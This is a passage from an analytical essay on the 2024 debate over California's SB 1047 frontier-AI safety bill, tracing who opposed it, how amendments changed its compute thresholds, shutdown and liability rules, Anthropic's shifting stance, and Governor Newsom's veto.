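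The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to Newsom in August. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), it called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. NetChoice and its allies told him that the harms were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties. The same objection applies to any law that prevents a kind of disaster that has never happened. The groups made a stronger point about CalCompute, which legislators had cut back while keeping most of the bill's duties.

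Chamber of Progress signed the same letter. The group noted in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that its corporate partners have no vote on its positions, so its signature does not prove what any one partner thought.

### The duties on cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power, and SB 1047 regulated them in this role whether or not they trained frontier models. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider had to record the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose and means of payment, including a credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, log the internet addresses the customer used, and keep the records for seven years. These are "know your customer" rules, like those banks follow to prevent money laundering.

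Amazon was reportedly concerned about these duties. Anthropic, an AI developer that cautiously supported the bill in August, also listed them among the problems the amendments had not fixed, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

The paperwork alone would have been a modest burden, since a company that sells someone $100 million of computing normally knows who is paying. Deciding when the duties applied could have been harder. Under the March text, a provider had to know how much computing was enough to match the performance of a 10^26 model, and even developers could not easily work that out. A customer might also have split a training run between several providers, so that each saw only part of it.

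Another clause required cloud providers and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and banned unlawful price discrimination. Wiener presented it as help for startups, which could not bargain for the discounts that larger companies received. The clause allowed cloud providers to give free or discounted access to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers, but this exception did not mention startups. Founders who relied on free cloud credits might have wondered whether they could still get them.

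### Did the bill favour the largest companies?

Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the law to keep out competitors. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue, and they have more influence over how officials interpret the rules. Democrats on the House Science Committee also warned in a published letter that the few regulated companies could shape the regulatory process to protect their power.

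Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all wrote to legislators with objections to SB 1047, and the trade groups that represented the biggest companies opposed the bill months before Y Combinator did. This opposition suggests that the companies did not expect to gain from the bill, and it is good evidence that they did not design it for themselves. But it does not settle what the bill's effect would have been. A company can benefit from a law it opposes if the law burdens its rivals even more, and OpenAI's preference for federal legislation is compatible with wanting rules that would favour established companies.

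SB 1047's June text set a threshold of $100 million per model, which favoured most startups over the largest companies. If complying cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), it would add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million model and 0.2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion one, while a developer spending $90 million would pay nothing. The charge of regulatory capture was stronger against the March text, under which a cheap but capable model could have brought a startup under the same rules as Google. Under the June text, the companies with the best grounds for complaint were the few challengers that had just grown large enough to spend $100 million on a model.

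## How did academics and members of Congress join the opposition?

Until August 2024, trade associations, investors and open-source programmers made most of the public case against SB 1047. In the first half of that month, a famous Stanford professor, researchers at seven University of California campuses and nine Democratic members of Congress put their objections in writing. Wiener could not easily dismiss them as lobbyists, although the industry was already making several of their arguments.

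### Fei-Fei Li's article

Li is a computer scientist who co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and journalists often call her the "godmother of AI". In mid-July, Fortune (2024) named her as a critic of the bill, alongside Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. In a Fortune commentary on 6 August, Li (2024) predicted that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee and discourage people from building on open models. She said it would be a "death knell" for academic AI and that it ignored bias and deepfakes. She also offered to help Wiener write a better law.

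Li wrote her article after the Assembly committee's June amendments and before the August amendments, and parts of it do not match the bill as it then stood. She wrote that the bill covered models that used a certain amount of computing "or cost $100 million to train", but the bill required both.

Li accepted that academic models fell below the threshold, but warned that more public investment could lift them over it. To cross it, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model. Li's own startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million in total, according to Fortune (2024), so one covered model would have used more than two-fifths of its funding.

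Li's warning about the kill switch was also wrong. She feared that programmers would stop building on downloaded models if someone else could delete them. In June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had explained that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this limit applied only to derivatives, not to covered models themselves. But the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer did not have to be able to shut down a copy on a student's computer, which it did not control. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a model's deletion, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

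Li's objection about liability was stronger. She wrote that the bill held the original developer responsible for misuse along with the person who committed it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied in an open letter that developers did not have to predict every use. They had to take reasonable precautions against a short list of catastrophes, and someone else's crime would not by itself have put them in breach. Still, the original developer had to allow for other people's modifications, including some expensive fine-tuning. That was a real burden for a company like Meta, but not for the "budding coders" Li mentioned, who would never have trained a covered model.

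Li's fears for universities depended on how Meta and similar companies would respond to the bill. Students and academic laboratories study open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. If the bill had led companies to keep their most capable models private, researchers would have kept the models already published but lost access to later ones. Startups risked losing access in the same way. Li called for more public investment in AI research but did not mention CalCompute, the part of the bill intended to provide some.

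She was right that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes, but California dealt with some of those problems in other bills. A lawyer said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* that Newsom signed 17 AI-related bills that year, on subjects including deepfakes and labelling.

### A divided field

The University of California statement came out in the same week as Li's article. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students signed it, according to CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce. Some postdoctoral researchers and students at Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed. The signatories expected companies to release fewer open models, which would harm research, and objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting".

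They also called the "near-term carve outs" for open-weight models insufficient. Their criticism was more careful than Li's because they conceded that the bill did not affect existing models.

Researchers at Caltech also wrote an open letter against the bill, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, opposed it. After the veto, Ng (2024) repeated in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that legislators should regulate applications instead of models. He added that the bill was confusing and that the testing it required would have been "security theater". He wanted more money for research into AI risks and more transparency about models. He also thanked LeCun for advocating open research and open source. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta held the same position.

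On 7 August, within a day of Li's article, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) defended the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that SB 1047 did not require a licence or a regulator's permission to train a model, and did not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had been careful. They thought catastrophic risks might emerge within years, and noted that the large developers had already promised to take many of the precautions in the bill. They saw state law as indispensable because Congress was gridlocked.

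The four professors' letter was not entirely accurate either, though it made the bill sound a little milder than it was, rather than harsher as Li had. The professors described the bill as relying on companies' own assessments of risk, although the June amendments had added outside audits from 2028. They also said the law would apply to every developer doing business in California, which the text did not state.

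Neither side claimed to know when AI models would become capable of causing a catastrophe. The University of California researchers thought that tests of dangerous capabilities were too unreliable to base legal duties on. Bengio and colleagues accepted that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered the risks probable and serious enough to justify testing and precautions. Better drafting could not have settled this disagreement, since any law against AI catastrophes would have to rely on some forecast. But Wiener could address the complaints about open models by changing the rules on derivatives.

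Academics disagreed about the bill even within the same university. Stuart Russell, who supported it, taught at Berkeley, where other researchers signed the statement against it. On 15 August, Bengio (2024) defended the bill in the magazine that had published Li. In early September, another group of academics, including Lawrence Lessig, called it a "solid step forward", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Because people choose whether to sign such letters, counting names would not show what most AI researchers thought.

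### Lofgren, the House Democrats and Pelosi

Zoe Lofgren represents San Jose and is the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. On 7 August she wrote to Wiener, supporting CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but asking the legislature to put the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Lofgren's main objection was about evidence. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill made companies follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. She saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and ample evidence that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode replied that the bill did not require companies to follow the guidance, and that the federal standards agency had issued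 detailed recommendations in July. The recommendations were still a draft, so Lofgren was right that the standards were unfinished.

She expected developers to stop releasing open-source models if they could be held liable for misuse. She cited a July report by a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them "at this time". The report was good evidence about existing models, but weaker evidence about the larger ones SB 1047 would have covered.

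Lofgren also thought that no entrepreneur would build on a model whose developer could "pull the plug". Yet many startups were already building on models that ran on the servers of OpenAI and other developers, who could cut off a customer at any time.

Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, said in a statement on 13 August that the bill would be "ineffective" and would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, as quoted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. Two days later, Lofgren and Khanna joined Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call quoted their argument that developers could not control what users did with a model without undermining users' rights, including privacy. The rest of the letter largely followed Lofgren's earlier one.

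The eight members sent their letter on the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with major amendments, so they were criticising a text that was about to change. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, that the amendments improved the bill but not enough. The House Science Committee Democrats also published this letter.

In a statement on 16 August, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*). She mentioned that a bipartisan House task force was already working on AI, and drew her criticisms mainly from Lofgren, the eight signatories and Li. She closed by saying she wanted a law that would help "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", as quoted by Publicnow.

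Lofgren and Eshoo made the fullest case for leaving the matter to Congress. They told Rivas that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that the national interest was greater here. They also argued that California could not stop a developer in another state from publishing a dangerous model, which Californians could then download. Wiener believed the law would apply to any developer doing business in California, which would have answered much of this objection if the courts had agreed.

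Gandhi replied that Congress could override the state whenever it passed a law of its own. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024). Progress was slow, and in June 2026 her committee was considering ten AI bills (Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup of 10 AI Bills*, 2026). Meanwhile, California House Democrats (2025) objected to a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Opposing SB 1047 on federal grounds did not commit the delegation to opposing state regulation in general.

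### An unusual intervention

Members of Congress have no formal role in making state law and usually leave it to state legislators. Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely contacted the California legislature about its bills, and the eight signatories admitted that their letter was "somewhat unusual". They also asked a Democratic governor to reject a Democrat's bill before the legislature had passed it.

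Such appeals had precedents. In 2013, Lofgren and other California representatives urged Governor Jerry Brown to sign a bill limiting how much local police helped federal immigration authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional representatives urge Brown to sign immigration bill* (2013). Members had made a similar request the year before, but Brown vetoed that version. Immigration is a federal responsibility, though, so they had an obvious reason to comment, whereas the signatories in 2024 had to argue that AI safety was a federal matter too.

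The intervention by Pelosi and other members of Congress fits Patashnik's idea of opportunity, which depends on whether politicians or others will amplify a grievance. By mid-August the bill's opponents had lost every vote, and Newsom was their best remaining chance. Pelosi and her colleagues could go beyond the trade associations' argument that the bill was bad for business and tell him that prominent Democrats would support a veto. Several of these members represented Silicon Valley or San Francisco, where many of the people who objected to the bill lived and worked. KQED reported that the bill's opponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to their cause.

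Journalists also pointed to a personal rivalry. Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's House seat and might have had to run against her daughter Christine for it. This does not establish why Pelosi opposed the bill.

### Did the arguments come from Andreessen Horowitz?

Michaël Trazzi, who made a documentary about SB 1047, compared the letters against it and concluded that Li, then members of Congress, and finally Pelosi had repeated arguments from Andreessen Horowitz's early lobbying. At the time, a San Francisco Chronicle article, republished by Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, said the House members' arguments appeared to echo those of Meta and venture capitalists. But people can also make similar arguments because they have read the same bill and commentary. The citations show which of these writers openly relied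 on one another.

| Date in August 2024 | Statement | Whom it cites among the bill's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Andreessen Horowitz to Wiener | None of the others listed here |
| 6 | Li in Fortune | None |
| 7 | Lofgren to Wiener | Neither Li nor Andreessen Horowitz |
| 15 | Eight House Democrats to Newsom | Li, according to a report quoted by Astral Codex Ten |
| 16 | Pelosi | Lofgren, the eight House Democrats and Li |
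| 22 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce to Newsom | Lofgren and Khanna |
| 27 | R Street Institute's coalition to Newsom | The eight House Democrats |

The later part of Trazzi's account is well documented. Pelosi referred readers to Li by name, and Ng praised Li and her Stanford institute for having "connected with politicians".

Pelosi's wording suggests that a business group was involved too. On 7 August, CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* summarised Li as warning of "significant unintended consequences that will stifle innovation". Li had used both halves of that phrase, but in different paragraphs. Pelosi's statement introduced Li in nearly the same words as the Chamber and gave nearly the same summary of her warning. Either half of the phrase alone would be weak evidence, because an earlier coalition letter published by the R Street Institute had used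 both. But the whole passage is so similar that coincidence is unlikely, and Pelosi's office probably drew on the Chamber's summary or something derived from it.

The evidence linking Li's opposition to Andreessen Horowitz is much weaker. She opposed the bill at least two weeks before the firm sent its August letter, although its public campaign had started in June and could have influenced her. Both called the threshold arbitrary and misread the shutdown requirement. Her misreading need not have come from the firm, because the same mistake had been circulating since at least April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis described a "kill switch" that would stop all copies. Li also wrote about students, public research and deepfakes, while the firm concentrated on perjury, vague wording and the constitutional limits on state law. The firm's letter does not contain her mistake about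 the $100 million threshold.

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's company, World Labs, and a report quoted by Astral Codex Ten criticised Fortune and the members of Congress for not mentioning this. Fortune's author note called Li a computer scientist and repeated her "godmother" nickname, but did not mention World Labs. Readers had good reason to want to know about the investment, but it is not evidence that the firm supplied her arguments.

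Lofgren's letter and the firm's both cited an article in The Verge about Meta's decision not to release a model in the European Union, as evidence that companies might withhold models from California. Lofgren's staff may have found the article in the firm's letter, sent five days earlier, or simply by reading The Verge, a popular technology site. Her other sources included a Stanford paper on open models and the federal report on open weights, neither of which the firm had cited. Lofgren probably did not borrow from Li's article, because her footnoted letter was dated only a day after it.

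Arguments could have spread through private conversations without appearing in citations. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff were in constant contact with academics, companies, open-source developers and venture capital firms about the risks of AI. They did not name the firms or say what advice the firms had given on SB 1047.

Business groups in turn used arguments from members of Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and Khanna's statement when it wrote to Newsom, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) quoted the eight House Democrats. Business groups that had opposed the bill since the spring could now present the governor with objections from members of his own party.

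## Did amending the bill reduce the opposition?

Between March and August 2024, Wiener and the Assembly's committees removed or narrowed many of the clauses that opponents had attacked. If those clauses had caused the opposition, it should have shrunk, at least among the groups whose complaints the amendments addressed. The AI company Anthropic went from withholding its support to judging that the bill was probably worth having. Several organised opponents acknowledged the changes but still opposed the bill.

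### The amendments

Three of the ten amended versions listed in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), those of 5 June, 20 June and 19 August, contained most of the important changes. On 5 June, Wiener added the $100 million floor and deleted the rule about models with similar performance. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Amended / Bill* (2024) also shows a softer legal standard. Developers seeking an exemption now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was not dangerous, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it was. The text added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

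The 5 June version of the bill was the first to limit a developer's responsibility for changes other people made to its model. A copy stopped counting as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. Applying this rule required knowing the original total, so developers had to give others enough information to work it out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, described this as telling people how many operations the developer had used so that they could divide by four.

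Wiener also tried to exempt openly licensed models from the shutdown requirement. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* linked this change to the worries of open-source developers. The exemption applied to licences that the licensor did not grant "on a discretionary basis", wording that the California Chamber of Commerce found needlessly hard to interpret. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the complaint and rewrote the clause. From 20 June, the shutdown requirement excluded derivatives outside the developer's control.

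The committee replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but some of its other amendments made the bill stricter. It required outside audits from 2028. It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to other machines and claim the copy was an exempt derivative. The committee thought the earlier requirement to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model might only oblige developers to try not to, so it substituted a plain prohibition.

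The 3 July version kept both compute thresholds, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). The largest set of concessions came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill. These changes appeared in the printed text four days later. The table traces the disputed provisions through to the final wording in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

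| Provision | March | June (20 June text) | July | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and cost | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | As in June | As in June |
| Fine-tuning threshold for a new covered model | None | 3 × 10^25 operations | As in June | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Shutdown duty | The model and all copies and derivatives in the custody of "a person" | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | As in June | Training, and only those models and derivatives the developer controls |
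| Legal standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Perjury | Applied to safety determinations | Applied to certificates of compliance | Still in the bill | Removed |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | As in June | No division; the agency itself, with a nine-member board |
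| Maximum penalties for developers | 10 percent of development cost without labour, then 30 percent; no harm necessary | As in March | Large penalties still possible without harm | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent; only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Cloud providers | Identify large customers and check them yearly; emergency shutdown; uniform prices | Identify customers and check them before each large use; shutdown; uniform prices | Identification and uniform prices still in the bill | Identification and shutdown; no uniform prices; fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation |

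The bill's sponsors said the August amendments answered particular complaints. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that startups and larger companies had both warned of unintended consequences from uniform pricing. Other critics had worried about the cost of a new institution. The amended bill replaced sworn certificates with statements of compliance, which were subject to existing law on false documents. Calvin also stressed that no agency could lower the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, and that people took on duties only if they did at least $10 million of fine-tuning themselves. Someone fine-tuning an already modified model would not have had to count the computing earlier developers had used.

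Wiener also added duties in August. The amendments required developers to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports, moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026, and introduced penalties for auditors who misrepresented their findings. A company that read the final text carefully could therefore have found new provisions to dislike.

### The two earlier examples under the amended texts

In the open-weight example, a developer spends $150 million on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a stranger then spends $1 million removing the safeguards. The June text still covered the original model. The fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $22.5 million at the developer's price per operation, so the stranger was far below it and had no duties. The developer remained responsible for guarding against what the stranger might do.

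The June amendment improved the bill by limiting how much retraining the original developer had to worry about. Anyone who retrained a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer and took over responsibility for the result. But the Assembly committee itself doubted that a company could guarantee a model's safety against all retraining below that limit, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little computing.

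The $10 million floor would have made no difference to this model, because reaching the operations threshold cost more than twice that. The other August changes mattered more. They required the developer to take reasonable care and made it responsible only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". If the stranger could have done the same damage as easily without the model, the developer was not responsible. The maximum penalty for a first violation was still $15 million, but the Attorney General could seek it only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

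The amendments would not have helped a developer whose own experts found that its model could help someone build a biological weapon once its refusals were removed, because publishing the weights would still have created an unreasonable risk. Wiener had made punishment for an honest mistake less likely, but he kept the duty to withhold a model that testing showed to be dangerous.

Startups got more from the amendments. A company spending $20 million to train a new model was outside the bill from 5 June, however well the model performed. The rules on fine-tuning took longer to settle. If the price of computing halved every two years from $100 million per 10^26 operations in 2024, a startup spending $8 million in 2028 to adapt someone else's covered model could buy 3.2 × 10^25 operations. That would have made it a regulated developer under the June text, with audits and annual certificates.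 It would have had no duties under the August text, because it spent less than $10 million.

On the same assumption about prices, the $10 million floor would have begun to matter in early 2027, when 3 × 10^25 operations first cost less than that. The floor would also have limited the agency, which could start changing the operations threshold that year. If officials had cut the threshold to 10^24 operations to catch small but dangerous modifications, the June text would have let them regulate a startup that spent a few hundred thousand dollars, but the August text would not have. Wiener had fully answered the complaint of startups that only wanted to adapt existing models cheaply.

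### Registered supporters and opponents

Committee analyses in California end with a list of organisations that have registered a position on the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee published one for its hearing on 2 April, and the Assembly committee published another for its hearing on 18 June, about two weeks after Wiener added the cost floor.

| Position | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Support, including the three sponsors | 41 | 39 |
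| Support if amended | 0 | 2 |
| Oppose unless amended | 0 | 2 |
| Oppose | 9 | 19 |

All nine April opponents were still on the list in June, and ten more had joined them. The early amendments did not shrink the registered opposition. They may still have slowed its growth, since more organisations take a position as a bill gets closer to passing, and several of the new opponents had little connection with AI.

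The lists are a poor guide to what happened among supporters, because organisations can disappear from a list simply by not sending a new letter. Three new supporters appeared by June, including the state council of the Service Employees International Union, but five of the April supporters were missing. One of these was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. It had not obviously changed its mind. In August, its *SB 1047* (2024) described the amended bill as an effort to support "responsible AI innovation" while addressing critical risks.

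The lists also do not show how much each organisation cared or how much influence it had. A student group at Harvard counts as much as the California Chamber of Commerce. No large AI developer appears on either list, although trade associations representing some of them do. Neither list includes the individual programmers and academics who shaped the public argument. Both lists predate the removal of the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, so they can only show whether the earlier concessions reduced opposition.

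### Anthropic's partial conversion

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case of an organisation that asked for specific changes and responded when it got some of them. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature adopted all its amendments. If the legislature adopted only some, Anthropic said it might or might not support the result.

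Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core". Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it, but the state would not decide the protocol's contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that officials could not yet know which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

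Anthropic's letter made six main requests and nine smaller ones. In the final text, the legislature granted about five in full, including removing the perjury and uniform pricing provisions and adding a clause directing courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol. It granted about six in part. For example, it dropped the Frontier Model Division but gave some of the division's powers to the Government Operations Agency. It refused about four. Cloud providers still had to identify their customers, and developers still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days Anthropic had proposed.

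In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and did not ask him to sign. It still worried, among other things, that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred and that auditors might lose focus on serious risks. It thought the state could manage these problems if officials used their powers with restraint.

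Anthropic named the clauses it wanted changed in advance and revised its judgement of the bill within a month of sending its list, which is good evidence that the bill's design affected at least one company's position. But Anthropic was an unusual critic. It already believed that AI might soon enable catastrophes and that private companies had too little incentive to prevent them. It also had a safety policy much like the one the bill required, so it could expect to comply more cheaply than a rival without one.

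Anthropic thought others would share its experience. In July it attributed the broad opposition "in large part" to provisions outside the bill's core safety measures, and hoped that removing them would bring in more supporters. In August it said the bill's proponents had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". Anthropic had an obvious reason to blame the bill's unpopularity on clauses it wanted deleted, and other critics' response to the August amendments gives its theory only limited support.

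Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI provide a fairer comparison than the trade associations, because on 8 August they too had asked for changes without calling for the bill's defeat. A week later, Wiener replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard they wanted him to clarify and let developers settle on specific tests after training. The final text also dropped the definition of open-source AI that they had criticised as too narrow. It required the agency to review the compute threshold every year, as they wished, but did not guarantee an increase. Developers still had to assess the risks of other people's modifications, the burden that mattered most to publishers of open models. Mozilla later asked Newsom to pursue alternatives, but the other two organisations did not join that request, and the amendments may have softened their position.

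### Why other opponents did not move

Some opponents objected to the bill's central idea, and no amendment that kept it could have satisfied them. On 27 August, eight groups, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the R Street Institute, asked Newsom to veto the bill in a letter published by the R Street Institute. They accepted that supporters had adopted several amendments "in good faith", but said these could not fix the bill's fundamental problem, that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". Andreessen Horowitz, Howard and Ng had taken much the same view in the spring and summer.

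A group that has lost the argument about a bill's details can also object on principle as a convenient way to keep opposing it. In April, Chamber of Progress complained mainly that the bill favoured derivative models over new ones. In August, it signed a letter about the difference between development and misuse. The group may have dropped its first complaint because the amendments had dealt with it, or it may have wanted the bill to fail all along. Either way, the clause it first attacked does not explain why it still opposed the bill in August.

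A simpler explanation for some critics' continued opposition is that the final bill kept provisions they objected to. It still let the Attorney General seek injunctions before any harm occurred, required developers to test for the effects of fine-tuning, and left cloud providers with paperwork and possible fines. Lofgren and Eshoo told the Speaker that Wiener had made "great improvements" but that problems remained with the bill's underlying construct. They knew about the amendments, since the letter from the House Science Committee Democrats mentions a memo on them that the committee's staff had prepared for Lofgren.

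The California Chamber of Commerce sometimes withdraws its opposition after a bill is amended, so its resistance to SB 1047 was not just habit. CalChamber's *Final Status Report* (2024) records that in the same session it moved from opposed to neutral on AB 1864, a pesticide bill, once legislators had limited new rules near schools to restricted-use products. In June, the Chamber said that Wiener's amendments to SB 1047 had taken "important steps in responding to the open-source community", but it still objected to the penalties, the cost to startups and the decision to regulate AI technology instead of its high-risk uses. One pesticide bill is limited evidence, but the comparison suggests that the Chamber thought the amendments had narrowed SB 1047 without removing what it disliked.

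Timing probably mattered more to the wider campaign. The claim that developers could go to prison had been circulating for about two months when Wiener removed the perjury clause on 15 August, and the Assembly passed the bill 13 days later. That left little time for the correction to reach everyone who had heard the claim. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, also thought the bill became a "lightning rod" partly because its first version included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that might affect open models. Weakening Germany's heating law had not undone the distrust that the first proposal caused, and something similar could have happened here on a smaller scale.

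Some descriptions of the bill also stayed in use after the clauses they described had changed. The Chamber of Progress argument quoted in the June analysis repeats a paragraph from the April one word for word, although Wiener had changed the rules on derivatives in between. Committee staff may have copied the paragraph, so the group was not necessarily at fault. The coalition's August letter has a similar problem. It says developers would have to *provide* "reasonable care" that their models won't create harm. The verb fits "assurance", the word in the old standard, better than "care", so the coalition may have put the new standard into a sentence written for the old one. The letter also quotes the House members' complaint, made before the amendments, that developers could not "certify certain outcomes". The final standard applied to a developer's conduct and did not require it to guarantee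 an outcome.

Distrust is harder to document. In the same letter, the coalition objected that the Government Operations Agency could revise the definition of a covered model, leaving developers "subject to regulatory whim". But the agency could not change either dollar floor. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* said that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the law would not apply to anyone below both floors who did not run a large computing cluster, unless legislators passed another law. The coalition's wording could reflect distrust of regulators, a careless reading or ordinary advocacy. The coalition credited the bill's supporters with good faith, so it does not seem to have thought that Wiener was deceiving anyone.

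The objection of principle and the duties left in the bill explain most of what the organised opponents said after 15 August. Late amendments and outdated descriptions of the bill better explain the opposition of founders and programmers who had signed a letter in June and had no staff to track changes. The evidence therefore supports the design explanation for Anthropic, is mixed for the open-source groups, and contradicts it for the coalition that opposed any regulation of model development.

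### What the concessions cost

Some supporters thought Wiener had made real concessions for very little in return. Mowshowitz thought that even the early June changes weakened the bill, and that the later compromises reduced its protections somewhat further.

Deleting the performance rule meant that a developer could avoid the bill by training a dangerous model efficiently. The Assembly committee thought it unlikely that the best models of 2024, which had used about 10^25 operations, could cause a critical harm. But it said it was "not unthinkable" that, as data and methods improved, a model trained with that much computing could one day do so. The final text would not have covered such a model unless legislators changed the law. The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25, a tenth of California's.

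The new limit on penalties weakened deterrence somewhat. A developer that skipped its safety tests but happened to cause no harm would have paid no fine, though it could still have faced a court order. Anthropic considered this an improvement, because a regulator enforcing the wrong tests could have locked the industry into poor practices. Whether it was an improvement depends on how much anyone knew in 2024 about making AI safe, since the power to enforce tests would have been useful only if good ones existed.

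The concessions also removed benefits meant for the people the bill had alarmed. Wiener had presented uniform pricing as a way to help startups compete, but dropped it partly because startups objected. The concessions also eliminated the Frontier Model Division and, with it, the open-source advisory committee. Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute in April while opposing the rest of the bill. After legislators cut CalCompute back, the group signed the coalition letter, which cited the cut as another reason for a veto.

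## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill?

By September 2024, Wiener had removed or narrowed most of the clauses that alarmed programmers and founders. Newsom based his veto mainly on how the bill decided which models to regulate, not on what remained of those clauses. His objection was somewhat at odds with what most of the bill's opponents wanted.

### The veto message

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it, or on "the system's actual risks". He thought a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that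 it held large systems to strict standards even for "the most basic functions".

Newsom thought the bill covered both too little and too much. These complaints are consistent, since anyone who considers size a poor measure of danger will expect a size threshold to miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. But Newsom exaggerated how much the bill covered. A company that used a covered model to sort its email would have had no duties under the bill, and the model's developer would have had to test it only for critical harms.

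Newsom also wanted more evidence, and said he would not settle for a law that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, presumably a study of how its capabilities and risks were developing. He mentioned the guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and his own agencies' work on threats to California's infrastructure. SB 1047 would have produced some evidence of this kind by requiring developers to test their models and keep records, but only after it became law.

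Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. This contradicted OpenAI and the House Democrats, who had asked him to leave frontier AI to the federal government.

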